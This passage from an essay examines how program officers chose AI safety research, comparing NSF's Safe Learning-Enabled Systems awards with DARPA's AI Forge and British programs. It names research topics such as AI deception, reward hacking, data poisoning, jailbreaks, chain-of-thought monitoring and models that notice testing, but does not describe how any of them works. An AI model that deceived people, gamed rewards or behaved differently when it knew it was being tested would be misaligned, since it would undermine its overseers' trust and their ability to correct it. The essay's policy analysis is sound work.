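The studies also measure success differently. Ginther and Heggeness counted later NIH grants as success, but another NIH panel awards those grants, so their finding partly reflects agreement between two sets of NIH reviewers. If the panels share a bias against risk, as Azoulay and Greenblatt's results suggest, a staff member who corrected for that bias would look like a poor judge of talent. The ARPA-E measures of papers, patents and commercial interest don't depend on the same reviewers, but they are weak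 measures of whether a project was important.

An AI safety officer might fund a young researcher, despite a mediocre review score, to look for signs of deception in AI systems. If the researcher finds a method that works, publishes one paper and then takes a job at an AI company to apply it, Ginther and Heggeness's measure would count the officer's choice as a mistake, because the researcher never won another NIH-style grant. Goldstein and Kearney's measure would rate the project the same as one whose paper nobody ever used. Neither measure would show that the grant had served the program's purpose.

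I don't think these studies settle whether program officers should have more discretion over AI safety grants. They do show that officials with discretion don't always drift toward low-risk projects, since ARPA-E's directors mostly didn't. NSF's officers may behave differently, and NSF has given them a fairly direct chance to show whether they do.

### Exploratory grants without outside review

In 1990 NSF began letting its program officers award Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) without outside review. The grants were meant for untested ideas that an ordinary panel might reject. A program could spend up to 5% of its budget this way, but officers across the agency used less than 1%. In 2009 NSF replaced SGER with Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research (EAGER), which work in much the same way and have also remained a small part of NSF's spending.

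Officers used little of the money they could award without reviewers, which is evidence against blaming conventional portfolios entirely on reviewers. But the 5% was a ceiling rather than a target, and officers may have stayed far below it for several reasons.

The obvious reason for program officers to avoid exploratory grants is fear of blame, since no panel shares the responsibility. The grants also take time, because a small one needs much of the same paperwork as a large one and the officer has to write the evaluation that reviewers would otherwise have supplied. An officer with a hundred proposals waiting might never get around to it. The money comes out of the program's ordinary budget, so every exploratory grant means rejecting something that a panel has already praised. Researchers also normally have to approach the officer first, and those outside the officer's network may not know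 they can.

NSF's staffing offers a way to test the first explanation. Some of its program officers are permanent employees, while others are scientists on loan from universities for a few years, and both groups work under the same rules. If fear of blame keeps officers from making exploratory grants, the visiting scientists should make more of them, because they will soon leave. If paperwork is the reason, the visitors should make about as many as permanent staff, or fewer because they are still learning the system. The comparison would be imperfect, because visitors may want to please the field they will return to. But it would isolate the effect of short terms far better than ARPA-E's records can, because everyone there serves a short term.

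NIH instead puts risky research in separate programs, which is roughly the optimal arrangement in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that its high-risk programs made 106 awards in 2021, worth $329 million over five years. That was 1.4% of the number it awarded through ordinary research grants that year. However, a separate program can give everyone outside it an excuse to stay cautious.

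### Testing discretion directly

All the studies above used decisions that agencies had already made for their own reasons. A funder could learn much more by assigning its methods at random, as NSF could in the structured experiments that its 2026 funding calls allow.

Ginther and Heggeness describe a design that would suit this question. After the usual peer review, the agency would randomly divide its panels into three groups. In the first, staff could choose freely among the proposals. In the second, they could depart from the scores only under written rules and would have to record each departure. In the third, the agency would pick at random among proposals that scored above some threshold. New Zealand's Health Research Council already does something like the third with 2% of its budget. It screens short proposals for eligibility and then awards grants of about $100,000 by lottery. In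 a survey, researchers who won these grants supported the system, but the survey didn't measure what they went on to discover.

In a proposal published by Brookings (2023), Azoulay suggests that NIH start by using its data on rejected applications to check whether the risk penalty also applies to scientists seeking a first grant. Azoulay also proposes randomized trials of changes to NIH's peer review that might reduce or even reverse the penalty.

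NSF's other recent changes will be harder to learn from. In December 2025 it lowered the minimum number of reviews for the whole agency at once, so no programs still use the old rule for comparison. Researchers could compare awards before and after the change, but the shutdown and the loss of staff happened at around the same time. If the planned X-Labs program funds bolder research than ordinary grants do, researchers won't be able to tell whether the cause was the amount of money, the way NSF chose the teams or the kind of team that applied.

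Sample size is another obstacle. If about 45% of grants succeed by some measure, an experiment comparing two ways of choosing grants would need about 1,550 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points at the usual level of significance. An AI safety program that makes forty awards a year would need nearly eighty years to run that experiment by itself.

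Program officers' choices are easier to study than the results of the projects they fund. An agency could give the same AI safety proposals to several program officers, let only some of them depart from the panel's ranking, and have outside experts compare how conventional the two groups' choices are. The experts could finish within months, before any of the research had succeeded or failed.

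## The NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

NSF's officers had to choose AI safety projects for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, much as ARPA-E's program directors chose energy projects and NIH staff chose young biomedical scientists. The program made two rounds of awards, in 2023 and 2024. NSF published the call and a summary of every first-round award, and a workshop of the program's investigators later produced a report on where the research should go next. NSF keeps the reviews and the rejected proposals confidential.

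### What the call required

A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a car that uses a neural network to recognize pedestrians. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $10 million a year for two years for research on making such systems safe "with high levels of confidence." NSF expected to make nine awards a round. Up to five would be Foundation projects, worth at most $800,000 over three years, and up to four would be Synergy projects, worth at most $1.5 million over four years.

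Nine awards at the maximum sizes, five of $0.8 million and four of $1.5 million, total exactly $10 million. NSF had therefore decided how widely to spread the money before any proposal arrived. A team that needed $3 million for experiments on a large AI model could not request it.

NSF also limited each investigator to one proposal per deadline, even as a consultant, and to two awards over the life of the program. The second limit was redundant because there were only two deadlines. The first could matter in a small field. If only twenty American academics worked on detecting deception in AI systems, at most twenty proposals per round could include one of them.

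The program had two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, which makes grants on risks from advanced AI among other causes, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total. The partners' employees could not join any proposal. The partners could watch the review process and see the proposals, unsigned reviews and panel summaries, but NSF ran the review and made the decisions. Any influence they had on the kind of research NSF funded probably came earlier, while the call was being drafted.

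Every proposal had to define safety for the whole system in plain English and support that definition with a mathematical or empirical one. It also had to list the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe, propose a way to measure its safety, and include a plan to validate that method. NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of four labeled sections covering these points, or if it was a Synergy proposal without an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

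An applicant working on a driving system might promise that the car will leave its lane less than once in 100,000 miles on dry roads, and then test this on a small vehicle. An applicant worried that future AI models might deceive their operators would first have to define deception precisely enough to measure it, and then find a present-day system that does something similar.

NSF also would not fund work that applied existing machine learning methods without considering safety, or work that made systems safer mainly by making them more accurate. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out a good deal of research on language models, such as defenses against people who deliberately "jailbreak" a chatbot by writing prompts that get around its safeguards. NSF may simply have wanted to avoid overlap. Michael Littman, who directed one of the three NSF divisions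 behind the program, told Federal News Network that the agency had other programs for problems in AI and computer security.

NSF stated that the program will be a success if developers of future learning-enabled systems can explain informally why their systems are safe in unpredictable environments and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. This is an outcome in the sense used here, which is rare among NSF's measures. But the call sets no date for it and no way to measure it, and the investigators' annual reports will mostly record outputs, as they do elsewhere at NSF.

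### Alignment without existential risk

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The word "alignment" doesn't appear in the call, but the list of undesirable behaviors includes "competently achieving unintended objectives," which describes misalignment well. A system that fails this way does the wrong task skillfully, so it may be more dangerous than one that makes obvious mistakes. NSF also wrote that safety might sometimes require reverse-engineering a learned model and inspecting its internal logic to find behavior that external testing would miss. The call also included "foundational" systems that others later adapt to many uses, which would cover the models behind chatbots.

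NSF did not frame the program around existential risk. Its introduction and program description covered extreme events, tail risks and "unknown unknowns," but not extinction, catastrophe or loss of human control. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, filed its $5 million under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence." Littman explained the program to Federal News Network by comparing software to bridges and airplanes, and he illustrated the danger of limited data with a facial recognition system trained mostly on white faces.

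The call's wording is consistent with officers wanting to avoid awkward subjects, but also with their wanting roboticists, statisticians and people worried about extinction all to apply. The omission doesn't seem to have put off the last group. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss existential risk from AI, announced the call as the result of "a year of negotiation" and thanked Open Philanthropy for making it possible. The post quoted the passages on inspecting models and monitoring them for anomalies as evidence that both kinds of research were in scope. One commenter called the program an incredible achievement and compared its size to an estimate of $10–50 million for global AI safety spending in 2020.

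Another commenter questioned how much the exclusions would achieve. The post had presented the rule on accuracy as a ban on safety research that also makes AI much more capable. The commenter's reading, which is closer to NSF's text, was that the rule only excludes projects whose safety benefit comes from better performance on standard tasks. A project that helped people understand how a model works would still qualify, even if developers could use the results to build stronger models.

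### The eleven first-round awards

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on October 31, 2023, 158 days after the deadline. It made eleven awards worth $10.9 million in total. It had planned to spend $10 million on at most five Foundation and four Synergy projects, so it must have exceeded the limit for at least one type. The average award was about $990,000, compared with the $1.11 million that nine awards from $10 million would imply. We would expect more and smaller awards if officers wanted to spread the money, but the difference is small, and they may just have received more good proposals than they had planned for.

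The awards went to fifteen institutions in thirteen states. Six of the eleven projects involved more than one institution, so there were eighteen institutional shares, averaging about $600,000 each over three or four years.

The table sorts the projects by the titles and short summaries in NSF's announcement. A project counts as generative if its title or summary mentions generative AI, language models or the generation of sequences. Of the remaining projects, those whose title or summary mentions robots, vehicles, power systems, control or autonomous systems count as physical, and the rest count as general.

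| Institutions | Subject | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Monitoring robots and stepping in when they act unsafely | Physical |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems during rare events | Physical |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with guarantees, drawing on robotics | Physical |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unknown obstacles | Physical |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | Physical |
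| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Physical |
| Harvard | Theoretical assurances for generative AI | Generative |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verifying the safety of AI that generates sequences | Generative |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike the data a system learned from | General |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safe reinforcement learning | General |
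| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Balancing safety and learning in unknown environments | General |

Six projects are physical, two are generative and three are general. The rule probably undercounts the physical ones. NSF's summary of the project by Pennsylvania and Berkeley doesn't mention a machine, but according to Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, the researchers planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario. A looser rule would also add the Michigan project, because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, is common in control. Six to eight of the eleven projects are therefore physical, and two are generative.

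Other project descriptions fit the sorting. Tucker describes the Illinois and South Carolina project as a way to pass control between a high-performing learned component and a more trustworthy backup. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid.

Whether a project studies robots or chatbots doesn't show how conventional it is. NSF's summaries are too short to show how established a project's methods are or how likely it is to produce a paper, but they are more informative about topics. The Harvard project, whose title refers to the "near and long term," seeks assurances that AI systems will not stray from their intended behavior. Researchers at UCLA and Illinois hope, among other things, to align AI with human values. None of the eleven summaries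 mentions deception, loss of control or inspecting a model's internal logic, although NSF had raised the last of these in its call. The researchers may be doing more than the summaries suggest, since NSF wrote them for the general public.

### Awards in the second round

Three second-round projects can be sorted the same way from their public descriptions. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, describes a generative project, an $800,000 award to two computer scientists at Illinois who plan to measure automatically when language models invent facts or contradict themselves. The other two projects are physical. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Purdue project on self-driving cars and delivery drones in near-collisions. The other, at Georgia Tech, combines control theory with machine learning. Georgia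 Tech received $400,000 for it, according to *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, and other institutions may have received shares too, since the project's title marks it as a collaboration.

Three awards are too few to show whether the mix changed. A reader could extend the count by applying the same rule to the list of funded projects linked from the archived program page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of a meeting of the program's investigators, describes most winners from the two rounds as having backgrounds in control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems. Formal methods use mathematical proof to check software and hardware, and cyber-physical systems are machines run by computers, such as drones and power grids.

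### Why so few generative projects?

The call's wording is the easiest explanation to check because the text is public. NSF asked for precise safety properties, stated assumptions and a way to validate them. A control theorist can define safety as staying within a set of allowed states, such as a drone staying below the ceiling, and prove that the controller keeps the drone there. Participants at the investigators' workshop said that safety is less well defined for chatbots and depends on context. A drone proposal would therefore fit NSF's required sections more easily than an equally important chatbot proposal.

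Applicants seem to have followed the call's text closely. The Georgia Tech project's public abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats several sentences of the call almost word for word. The researchers may have copied them, or a program officer may have helped, since officers can help write abstracts. Either way, the abstract is poor evidence of what the researchers would have proposed under a different call.

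The solicitation's wording can't fully explain which topics led to awards, so other factors must have mattered too. Besides autonomous systems, NSF listed health care, criminal justice and finance as areas of interest, but none of the eleven projects is mainly about any of those three. NSF also mentioned interpreting the internal logic of models, which no project summary discusses.

One reason may have been who was ready to apply. The workshop report names safety in robotics and control as the catalyst for the program, so its officers were probably already in touch with researchers in those fields. Applicants had 88 days between the call's publication and the first deadline, which favored people who already had a project in mind. ChatGPT was three months old when the call came out, so few academics probably had a plan ready for making chatbots safe. Researchers had almost eleven months to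 prepare for the second deadline. If readiness was the main reason, generative AI projects should be noticeably more common in the second round.

For comparison, projects in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a program run by the private funder Schmidt Sciences, include "Preventing Reward Hacking at Inference-Time with Reinforcement Learning," on models that earn a high score without doing the task, and "Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?", on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Researchers evidently propose such projects when a funder wants them. But many of the titles refer to reasoning models, which only became common after NSF's second deadline, so the difference from NSF's projects could be due to the year as easily as to the call for proposals.

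The reviewers could also have preferred physical projects. NSF picks reviewers from the fields its proposals represent, so if most proposals came from control theory, control theorists probably made up much of the panels. In that case the reviewers' preferences would partly result from who applied.

The remaining explanation is the officers' own caution. The silence about extinction and Littman's comparison with bridges both fit it. But a very cautious officer is unlikely to have written about systems that competently pursue the wrong objective, or recommended a project with "long term" in its title. NSF also gave Northeastern University a separate $9 million grant, almost as much as the whole first round, for a platform that lets researchers study the internal computations of large language models. Other officers may have been responsible for that grant, but it makes it hard to argue that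 NSF as an agency avoided the subject.

These explanations are also hard to separate, because the officers oversaw the call and chose the reviewers. An officer's caution could have influenced either the call or the choice of reviewers while leaving the final selection looking neutral.

#### What the rejected proposals would reveal

Suppose the first round drew 100 proposals. If 18 were about generative models, the 2 awards in that area would be a success rate of 11%, the same as 9 out of 82 for the rest, and the mix of awards would depend entirely on who applied. If 50 were about generative models, the same list of awards would mean a success rate of 4% for them and 18% for the others, and the gap would need explaining.

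With only eleven awards, chance could also explain much of why so few went to generative projects. If a third of the equally good proposals had been generative and NSF had picked eleven at random, it would have picked two or fewer generative projects about 23% of the time.

NSF could distinguish between some of these explanations without naming applicants. The number of proposals in each category would show how much the mix of awards reflects what researchers proposed and how much it reflects selection. Comparing average panel ratings with awards in each category would help separate the reviewers' influence from the program officers'. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had access to the proposals and unsigned reviews, so they may already know the answer, though they would presumably need NSF's permission to share it. The drafts from the year of negotiation would show whether anyone removed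 stronger language about advanced AI.

### The case that these were good choices

NSF wanted research that would let developers demonstrate with rigorous evidence that their systems are safe. Control theorists and formal methods researchers have worked on that problem for decades in aircraft and other machines. Under the published criteria, a strong proposal for a provably safe drone would have been a better choice than a vague one about deception in future AI. Self-driving cars can already kill people, so a method that prevents crashes is useful whatever happens with more advanced AI.

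Grant sizes also favor this kind of project. A share of $600,000 over three or four years can pay for a student or two and a small robot, but not for training a large language model. Researchers can still do useful work on smaller, openly available models, as the Illinois team plans to do, but universities are at much less of a disadvantage to AI companies in robotics. The workshop participants argued that companies give safety a lower priority because they find it hard to make money from, which makes it a good subject for public funding. That argument supports funding safety research but doesn't favor robots over chatbots.

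Methods developed on robots may also apply to other systems, and the team working with the four-legged robot hopes its own will apply to many kinds of learning-enabled systems. The team wants the robot to detect when its situation is unlike its training, and then to balance staying safe against learning more. Any AI system might need that ability, and it is much cheaper to study when the worst result is a damaged robot. Mallon quotes Nikolai Matni, who leads the project, saying "I'm okay with losing a few robots" if the failures eventually supply the data needed to avoid them.

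NSF may not be demanding guarantees out of timidity. Among its surveys, the workshop report cites a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and others that proposes building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Several of these researchers are well known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. People with those worries may want the same kind of proof that control theorists want, but for a harder problem.

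It is still uncertain whether methods from the physical projects will carry over to other systems. The participants acknowledged that verification tools struggle with large systems and that strong formal bounds on large language models are difficult to achieve. A drone's position is easy to describe mathematically, but nobody has a comparable description of all the ways a chatbot might mislead someone. If the methods still apply only to physical systems when the grants end, this part of the defense will look weaker.

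Whether the program displaced its goal depends on whose goal is meant. The first-round awards fit NSF's published aim. They fit Open Philanthropy's concern with advanced AI less closely, since only two of the eleven projects were on generative AI. But that mismatch came mostly from the call for proposals, which Open Philanthropy knew about and agreed to support, paying a quarter of the cost. The outcome looks more like a compromise between two funders with overlapping interests than a case of officers gradually drifting from a purpose.

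### What happened to the program

NSF has since archived the program. The call covered only fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so the archiving alone doesn't mean that NSF ended the program early. The archived page doesn't list a successor, and researchers who want to continue will have to find other funding. The Illinois team told Adams in 2024 that it planned to apply to NSF for more funding when its initial grant ended.

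The investigators met at the University of Pennsylvania on February 26, 2025. The ASSET Center hosted the meeting, which was also meant "to broaden the scope of SLES" (Safe Learning-Enabled Systems), according to the center's announcement, *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. Six NSF employees took part, including Littman and two of the program's four officers, Jie Yang and Anindya Banerjee. The organizers invited researchers in machine learning theory and natural language processing to join the control theorists.

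The research agenda from the meeting goes well beyond the 2023 call. One of the four working groups dealt with attacks and defenses, which NSF had excluded. It recommended more research on interpretability, AI agents that use tools, groups of cooperating models, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data to plant a hidden behavior. The workshop report includes "avoiding catastrophic failures" among the participants' definitions of safety but doesn't discuss human extinction or a loss of control over advanced AI.

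The officers' part in the workshop is some evidence that they did not want the field to stay narrow. The participants also had an interest in the result, since many of them could apply to a broader program. The workshop did not fund the new topics, and NSF would have had to publish a third call to find out whether officers would have funded them.

The three-year projects from the first round should end around late 2026, and the Purdue and Georgia Tech projects run until September 30, 2027. Investigators must submit a final report and a public summary of the outcomes within 120 days of the end of the grant, so both are due by late January 2028 for those two projects. NSF posts the summaries exactly as the investigators write them. To apply NSF's own test of success, a reader could then look for a developer outside the funded teams who has used one of these methods to show that a system is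 safe.

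## AI safety programs run by fixed-term managers and government institutes

NSF archived Safe Learning-Enabled Systems without naming a successor, but in June 2026 it helped launch AI Forge, a larger program on related problems, with DARPA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office since renamed. AI Forge's manager works at DARPA on a fixed term, and the program's stated purpose is national security. In Britain, the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also fund AI safety research, and many of their staff don't expect to spend a career there. If the incentives of a permanent research agency make safety portfolios conventional, these programs should have less conventional ones.

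### How AI Forge got its subjects

The White House chose the broad topics in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The plan called for a DARPA-led program on AI interpretability (making the behavior of AI systems understandable to people), AI control (getting them to do reliably what people intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping them working under deliberate attack). An officer who funds research on control is therefore carrying out a presidential plan and has a good answer for any politician who asks why, a protection NSF's officers lacked in 2023.

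The agencies then held a workshop in January 2026 to turn the three subjects into research problems. According to the resulting report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, eight leading AI companies took part, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. They agreed on fifteen challenges, five for each subject. DARPA doesn't mention any university researchers at the workshop, although universities will do all the research.

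Some of the fifteen have titles unlike those of NSF's 2023 awards, such as "Agentic AI Interpretability for Auditable Autonomy" and "Secure Sandboxing for Agentic AI." DARPA's report covers deception and the inspection of a model's internal logic, both missing from NSF's first-round summaries. It also covers AI systems that notice when someone is testing them, and it lists "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems" among the things the research should prepare for.

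That agenda looks less conventional, but three years had passed, and by 2026 the AI companies were working on most of these problems themselves. A list that eight of them could agree on is unlikely to contain much that any of them thought strange. Consensus also tends to remove whatever only one or two participants care about. The fairest comparison would be with a list NSF drew up alone in 2026, but no such list exists.

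DARPA also justifies the subjects differently. The report begins with AI in warfighting, where systems have to act in life-or-death situations faster than people can supervise them, and human extinction is not part of its justification. This fits the prediction that officers will fund an awkward subject more easily under a description that politicians like. At least some people who worry about extinction don't seem to mind. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (Marge, 2026) is a letter from the program's manager inviting universities to take part. Someone reposted it on the forum LessWrong with a note calling the project a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use.

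### The first funding cycle

On June 1, 2026, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could do and gave them three weeks to respond. In the request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA promised several "Project Ventures" awards each year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. Each university could send only one response, approved by a vice president for research or someone of similar rank. DARPA said it would not read submissions from individual professors.

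Besides research, DARPA's request for AI Forge asked whether a university could handle classified work, what partnerships it had with defense contractors, whether it had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection, and what technology it had passed on to users. These questions are reasonable if projects have to start quickly, but a cautious official would also want the answers on file. ARPA-E's directors gave little weight to reviewers' ratings of qualifications and management, whereas DARPA asked about capabilities before anyone had proposed a project. The request was for planning, not a competition, so its questions don't show how the program weighs proposals.

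The competition followed in the summer. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, describes the procedure in *About AI Forge*. Riverside Research, the outside administrator, posts the solicitation, collects the abstracts and passes them to the Governing Council. The council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates the subcontracts, and twelve months later the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

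AI Forge has a fixed-term manager, but he doesn't choose the projects alone, as an ARPA-E director more or less does. GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors but not the members of the council. How the council chooses projects could matter more than the manager's term. Suppose each sponsor had one vote, and three of them loved an odd proposal while ten disliked it. The proposal would lose a majority vote. If each sponsor could instead insist on one project, and one of the three picked this proposal, it would be funded, and the portfolio would probably contain more surprising projects. ARPA-E's directors liked proposals with a single enthusiastic reviewer, and a council could do the same.

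Three rules of the first cycle probably affected the mix of applicants.

The total budget for a project could not exceed $1.5 million, half the upper figure that DARPA had mentioned in June. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, listed AI Forge at $40 million in a release about its agreement with NSF, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. If all of that money went to projects, it would pay for 13 at $3 million each or 26 at $1.5 million. The lower cap could reflect a wish to fund more projects, or caution about the first round of an untested program. Computing costs don't count toward the main budget estimate, because the program plans to provide access to AI models and cloud computing. This removes an obstacle that NSF's grantees faced.

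The lead researcher and any co-leads also had to be American citizens or permanent residents, though other foreign researchers could take part with approval.

The AI Forge rule with the largest effect may be that each university could submit only one abstract, on one challenge. NSF had limited each investigator to one proposal, so a big university could still send ten. Under AI Forge, somebody at the university has to choose, and the administration has to provide a letter of endorsement. If a university has five groups with ideas, four drop out before anyone in the program sees their ideas. A vice president who wants to win will be tempted to choose the most senior team with the longest record. Researchers can get around the rule by joining another university's submission as co-leads, but they need to know somebody there.

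This moves part of the selection to 129 research offices, which leave no public record of why they preferred one idea to another. When a program officer departs from a panel's ranking, researchers can at least reconstruct the decision from agency files, as Goldstein and Kearney did at ARPA-E.

The first cycle had closed by August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The counters on the program's website then showed 129 participating institutions, no open challenges, no active projects and no published outcomes. On November 25, 2026, the site still listed no awards. It also still gave October 23 as the date for a new schedule, so it may be out of date, and Riverside Research may have signed subcontracts that don't appear there.

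### Revising the challenges every six months

DARPA and NSF plan to revise the list of challenges every six months because AI research changes quickly. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives the second list, which has nine challenges instead of fifteen. The list adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which means justifying trust in a system for a particular use.

Much of the fourth subject rearranges material from the first list, which already had a challenge on judging AI-generated science under interpretability and one on evidence for "mission assurance" under control. The new heading has challenges similar to both. The clearest addition is "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation," a topic that had been only part of the challenge on sandboxing. Several titles disappeared, including those on the provenance of AI components and on systems that keep learning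 after deployment, though the broader new challenges may cover parts of them. GovSignals does not explain individual changes.

A program that rewrites its list twice a year won't use an outdated one for long. NSF, by contrast, wrote its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call once and used it for both rounds.

The agencies revise AI Forge's list of challenges faster than projects produce results. A project lasts twelve months, and the list will change about twice during that time. The second list appeared before the website showed any projects from the first, so its writers can't have learned anything from finished AI Forge research. They were presumably responding to events elsewhere or to sponsors' requests. A list that changes this often favors researchers who can write quickly about the current concern. Universities that were not selected may submit a revised idea in a later cycle, but only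 if it matches that cycle's challenges.

### The British programs

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. It opened in 2023, mainly to test advanced AI models, and it hires many of its researchers on fixed-term contracts or secondments. Several work on the same problems that the institute funds others to study, so they depend less on outside panels to judge proposals.

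The institute's first scheme was the Systemic Safety Grants. In May 2024 the government announced up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from the effects of AI, such as the spread of deepfakes or the failure of an AI system in a hospital or bank. Christopher Summerfield, one of the institute's research directors, led the scheme with Shahar Avin, who was on secondment. The first phase opened that October with £4 million and grants of up to £200,000, enough for about twenty projects at the maximum size. Applicants had to be based in Britain but could have partners abroad.

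The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5 million and the same maximum grant. It covered safeguards against misuse, control, alignment and societal resilience, which moved the institute's grants closer to the behavior of AI systems.

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It argued that today's methods of controlling AI would probably not be enough for more capable systems. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had made its first 60 grants, to researchers in eight countries. The money came from a coalition that includes the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and, later, OpenAI and Microsoft. An outside board that includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI,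 advises the institute on the program.

In its research agenda, the project seeks ideas from computational complexity theory, economics, game theory and cognitive science as well as machine learning. Ginexi and her colleagues similarly brought statisticians and engineers into addiction research. A complexity theorist may have published nothing on AI safety, so a funder who invites one accepts that the usual signs of a strong proposal will be missing.

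Over fourteen months, the institute's schemes moved from harms that any politician can picture toward the harder question of whether people can control more capable AI. If officials avoided awkward subjects, we would expect the opposite. The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in the middle of this period, but it still launched the Alignment Project five months later.

ARIA is a separate agency that Parliament created in 2022 to back research too speculative for ordinary funders. Its founding law lets it give particular weight to potential benefits when funding work with a high risk of failure, and the government can't dissolve it in its first ten years. ARIA's program directors serve for a few years and have wide freedom over what they fund, much like DARPA's managers.

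David Dalrymple designed ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program around quantitative safety guarantees, the subject of a 2024 paper he led that participants at NSF's workshop cited. The program aims to build tools for checking an AI system's work against a mathematical model of the world, so that a power grid, for example, could use advanced AI with a proven limit on the chance of disaster. Applicants had to contribute a piece of this plan, such as the mathematical language for the models, the AI that writes the proofs or a test in a real industry.

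ARIA later moved away from funding its own specialized AI systems and put more effort into mathematical and software tools, because it judged that general-purpose models were improving fast enough to do much of the specialized systems' work. An NSF officer whose grants run for three or four years under a fixed call would find it much harder to make a similar change.

### The programs side by side

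| Program | Who chooses projects | Staff terms | Money | Largest award | Awards | Declared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Governing Council | Fixed-term manager at DARPA | $40 million | $1.5 million for a year, first cycle | None listed by late November 2026 | AI for national security |
| Systemic Safety Grants | AI Security Institute, with Britain's research council body | Many on fixed terms or secondment | £4 million in the first phase | £200,000 | About 20 | Protecting society from AI's effects |
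| Challenge Fund | AI Security Institute | As above | £5 million | £200,000 | At least 25 if it spent everything | Open questions in AI safety and security |
| Alignment Project | AI Security Institute, with an advisory board | As above | £27 million by February 2026 | £1 million | 60 in the first round | Making advanced AI act as intended |
| Safeguarded AI | One program director | A few years | £59 million | Varies by call | Several calls since 2024 | Mathematical guarantees for advanced AI |

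Safeguarded AI is probably the least conventional program in the table, because it commits a large sum to one disputed idea. Yet like the NSF program, which seemed conventional, it aims for mathematical guarantees and has paid people who work on formal methods. Whether a project is conventional depends on its purpose as well as its methods. Proofs about drones are established engineering, but a proof about what a very capable AI system will do to a power grid would be new.

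A program with one director also relies on one theory. If nobody can write a mathematical model of the world that is accurate enough to be useful, most of the £59 million will have paid for tools that serve other purposes. The Alignment Project's 60 grants are less exposed to this risk because they don't all rest on the same assumption. They average less than £450,000 each, since the institute planned to fund a second round from the same £27 million.

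### One year to a demonstration

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards averaged roughly $250,000 to $330,000 a year. An AI Forge project can spend $1.5 million in a year, four to six times as much. After university overhead, that would pay for nine or ten people at $100,000 each. Few professors can recruit nine people and have them produce something within twelve months, and a new doctoral student would still be taking courses when the project ended, so the money suits existing groups that already work on the problem.

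The deadline also changes which ideas are worth proposing. Suppose a conventional project takes six months on average to produce its result, and an unconventional one takes three years on average but is worth three times as much. Suppose also that a team still waiting for its result has the same chance of getting it in the next month, however long it has already waited. The chance of having the result by time t is then 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average wait.

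| | Conventional | Unconventional |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it succeeds | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of a result within 12 months | 86% | 28% |
| Expected value after 12 months | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chance of a result within 36 months | nearly 100% | 63% |
| Expected value after 36 months | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The unconventional project is worth almost twice as much as the conventional one over three years, but the two are worth the same over one year. Anyone who considers only one year and even slightly dislikes failure will therefore pick the conventional project.

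This is too hard on short awards in one way, because a funder could renew the unconventional project twice, giving it the full three years, or drop it early if the team turned out to be incompetent. In the example, a team with nothing to show after twelve months has the same prospects as on the day it started, but it has to tell the Governing Council that it has nothing to show, alongside teams with working software. The harm comes from judging renewals by the demonstration, and a council could avoid it by expecting most of its unusual projects to return without results.

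Demonstrations also favor results that can be shown on a screen, such as a tool that flags a misbehaving AI agent. A careful argument that no such tool can work against a sufficiently capable agent can't be shown this way, though it might be more useful to anyone planning to rely on such a tool.

DARPA describes the AI Forge projects as high-risk and high-reward, and may well mean it. Its managers have long worked to tight deadlines, and the agency has a good record with them. In AI Forge, though, pressure to finish projects has largely replaced pressure to publish.

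### Defense sponsors and company interests

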